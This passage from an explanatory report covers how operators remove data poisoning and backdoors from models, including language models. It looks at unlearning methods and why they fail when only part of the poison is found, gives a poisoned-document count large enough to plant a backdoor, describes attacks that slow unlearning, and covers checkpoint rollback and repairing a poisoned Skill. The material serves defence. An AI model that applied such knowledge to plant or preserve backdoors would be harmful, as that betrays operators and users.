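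Retraining removes only the poison that the operator has found. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that the remaining poisoned records can bring a backdoor back, and propose an unlearning method for operators who have identified only part of the poison. The method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the one it builds on. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get rapidly worse when the operator has found less than 80% of the bad records.

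Even finding a much higher percentage of the poison may not be enough for a language model, because the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share of the training data. If an attacker planted 10,000 documents and the operator found 97% of them, 300 would remain, more than the 250 that created a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An operator who can trace the poison to a source should therefore consider removing everything from that source, including records that look harmless.

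Attackers can also target unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who submit specially designed records and later ask the operator to delete them, which makes some unlearning methods much slower.

An operator who keeps regular checkpoints of a deployed learner seldom has to choose between unlearning and full retraining. If the first poisoned record arrived on Tuesday, the operator can start from Monday's checkpoint, which predates the poison, and repeat only the training since then. This takes far less computation than full retraining, but the operator must have kept Monday's checkpoint and know when the attack began. A Skill like SkillOpt's can be even simpler to repair. Koh and colleagues deleted the attacker's rule from one poisoned Skill, and the number of tagged questions that produced the attacker's phrase fell from 200 to 0, while the score on ordinary questions stayed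 at 174 of 200.
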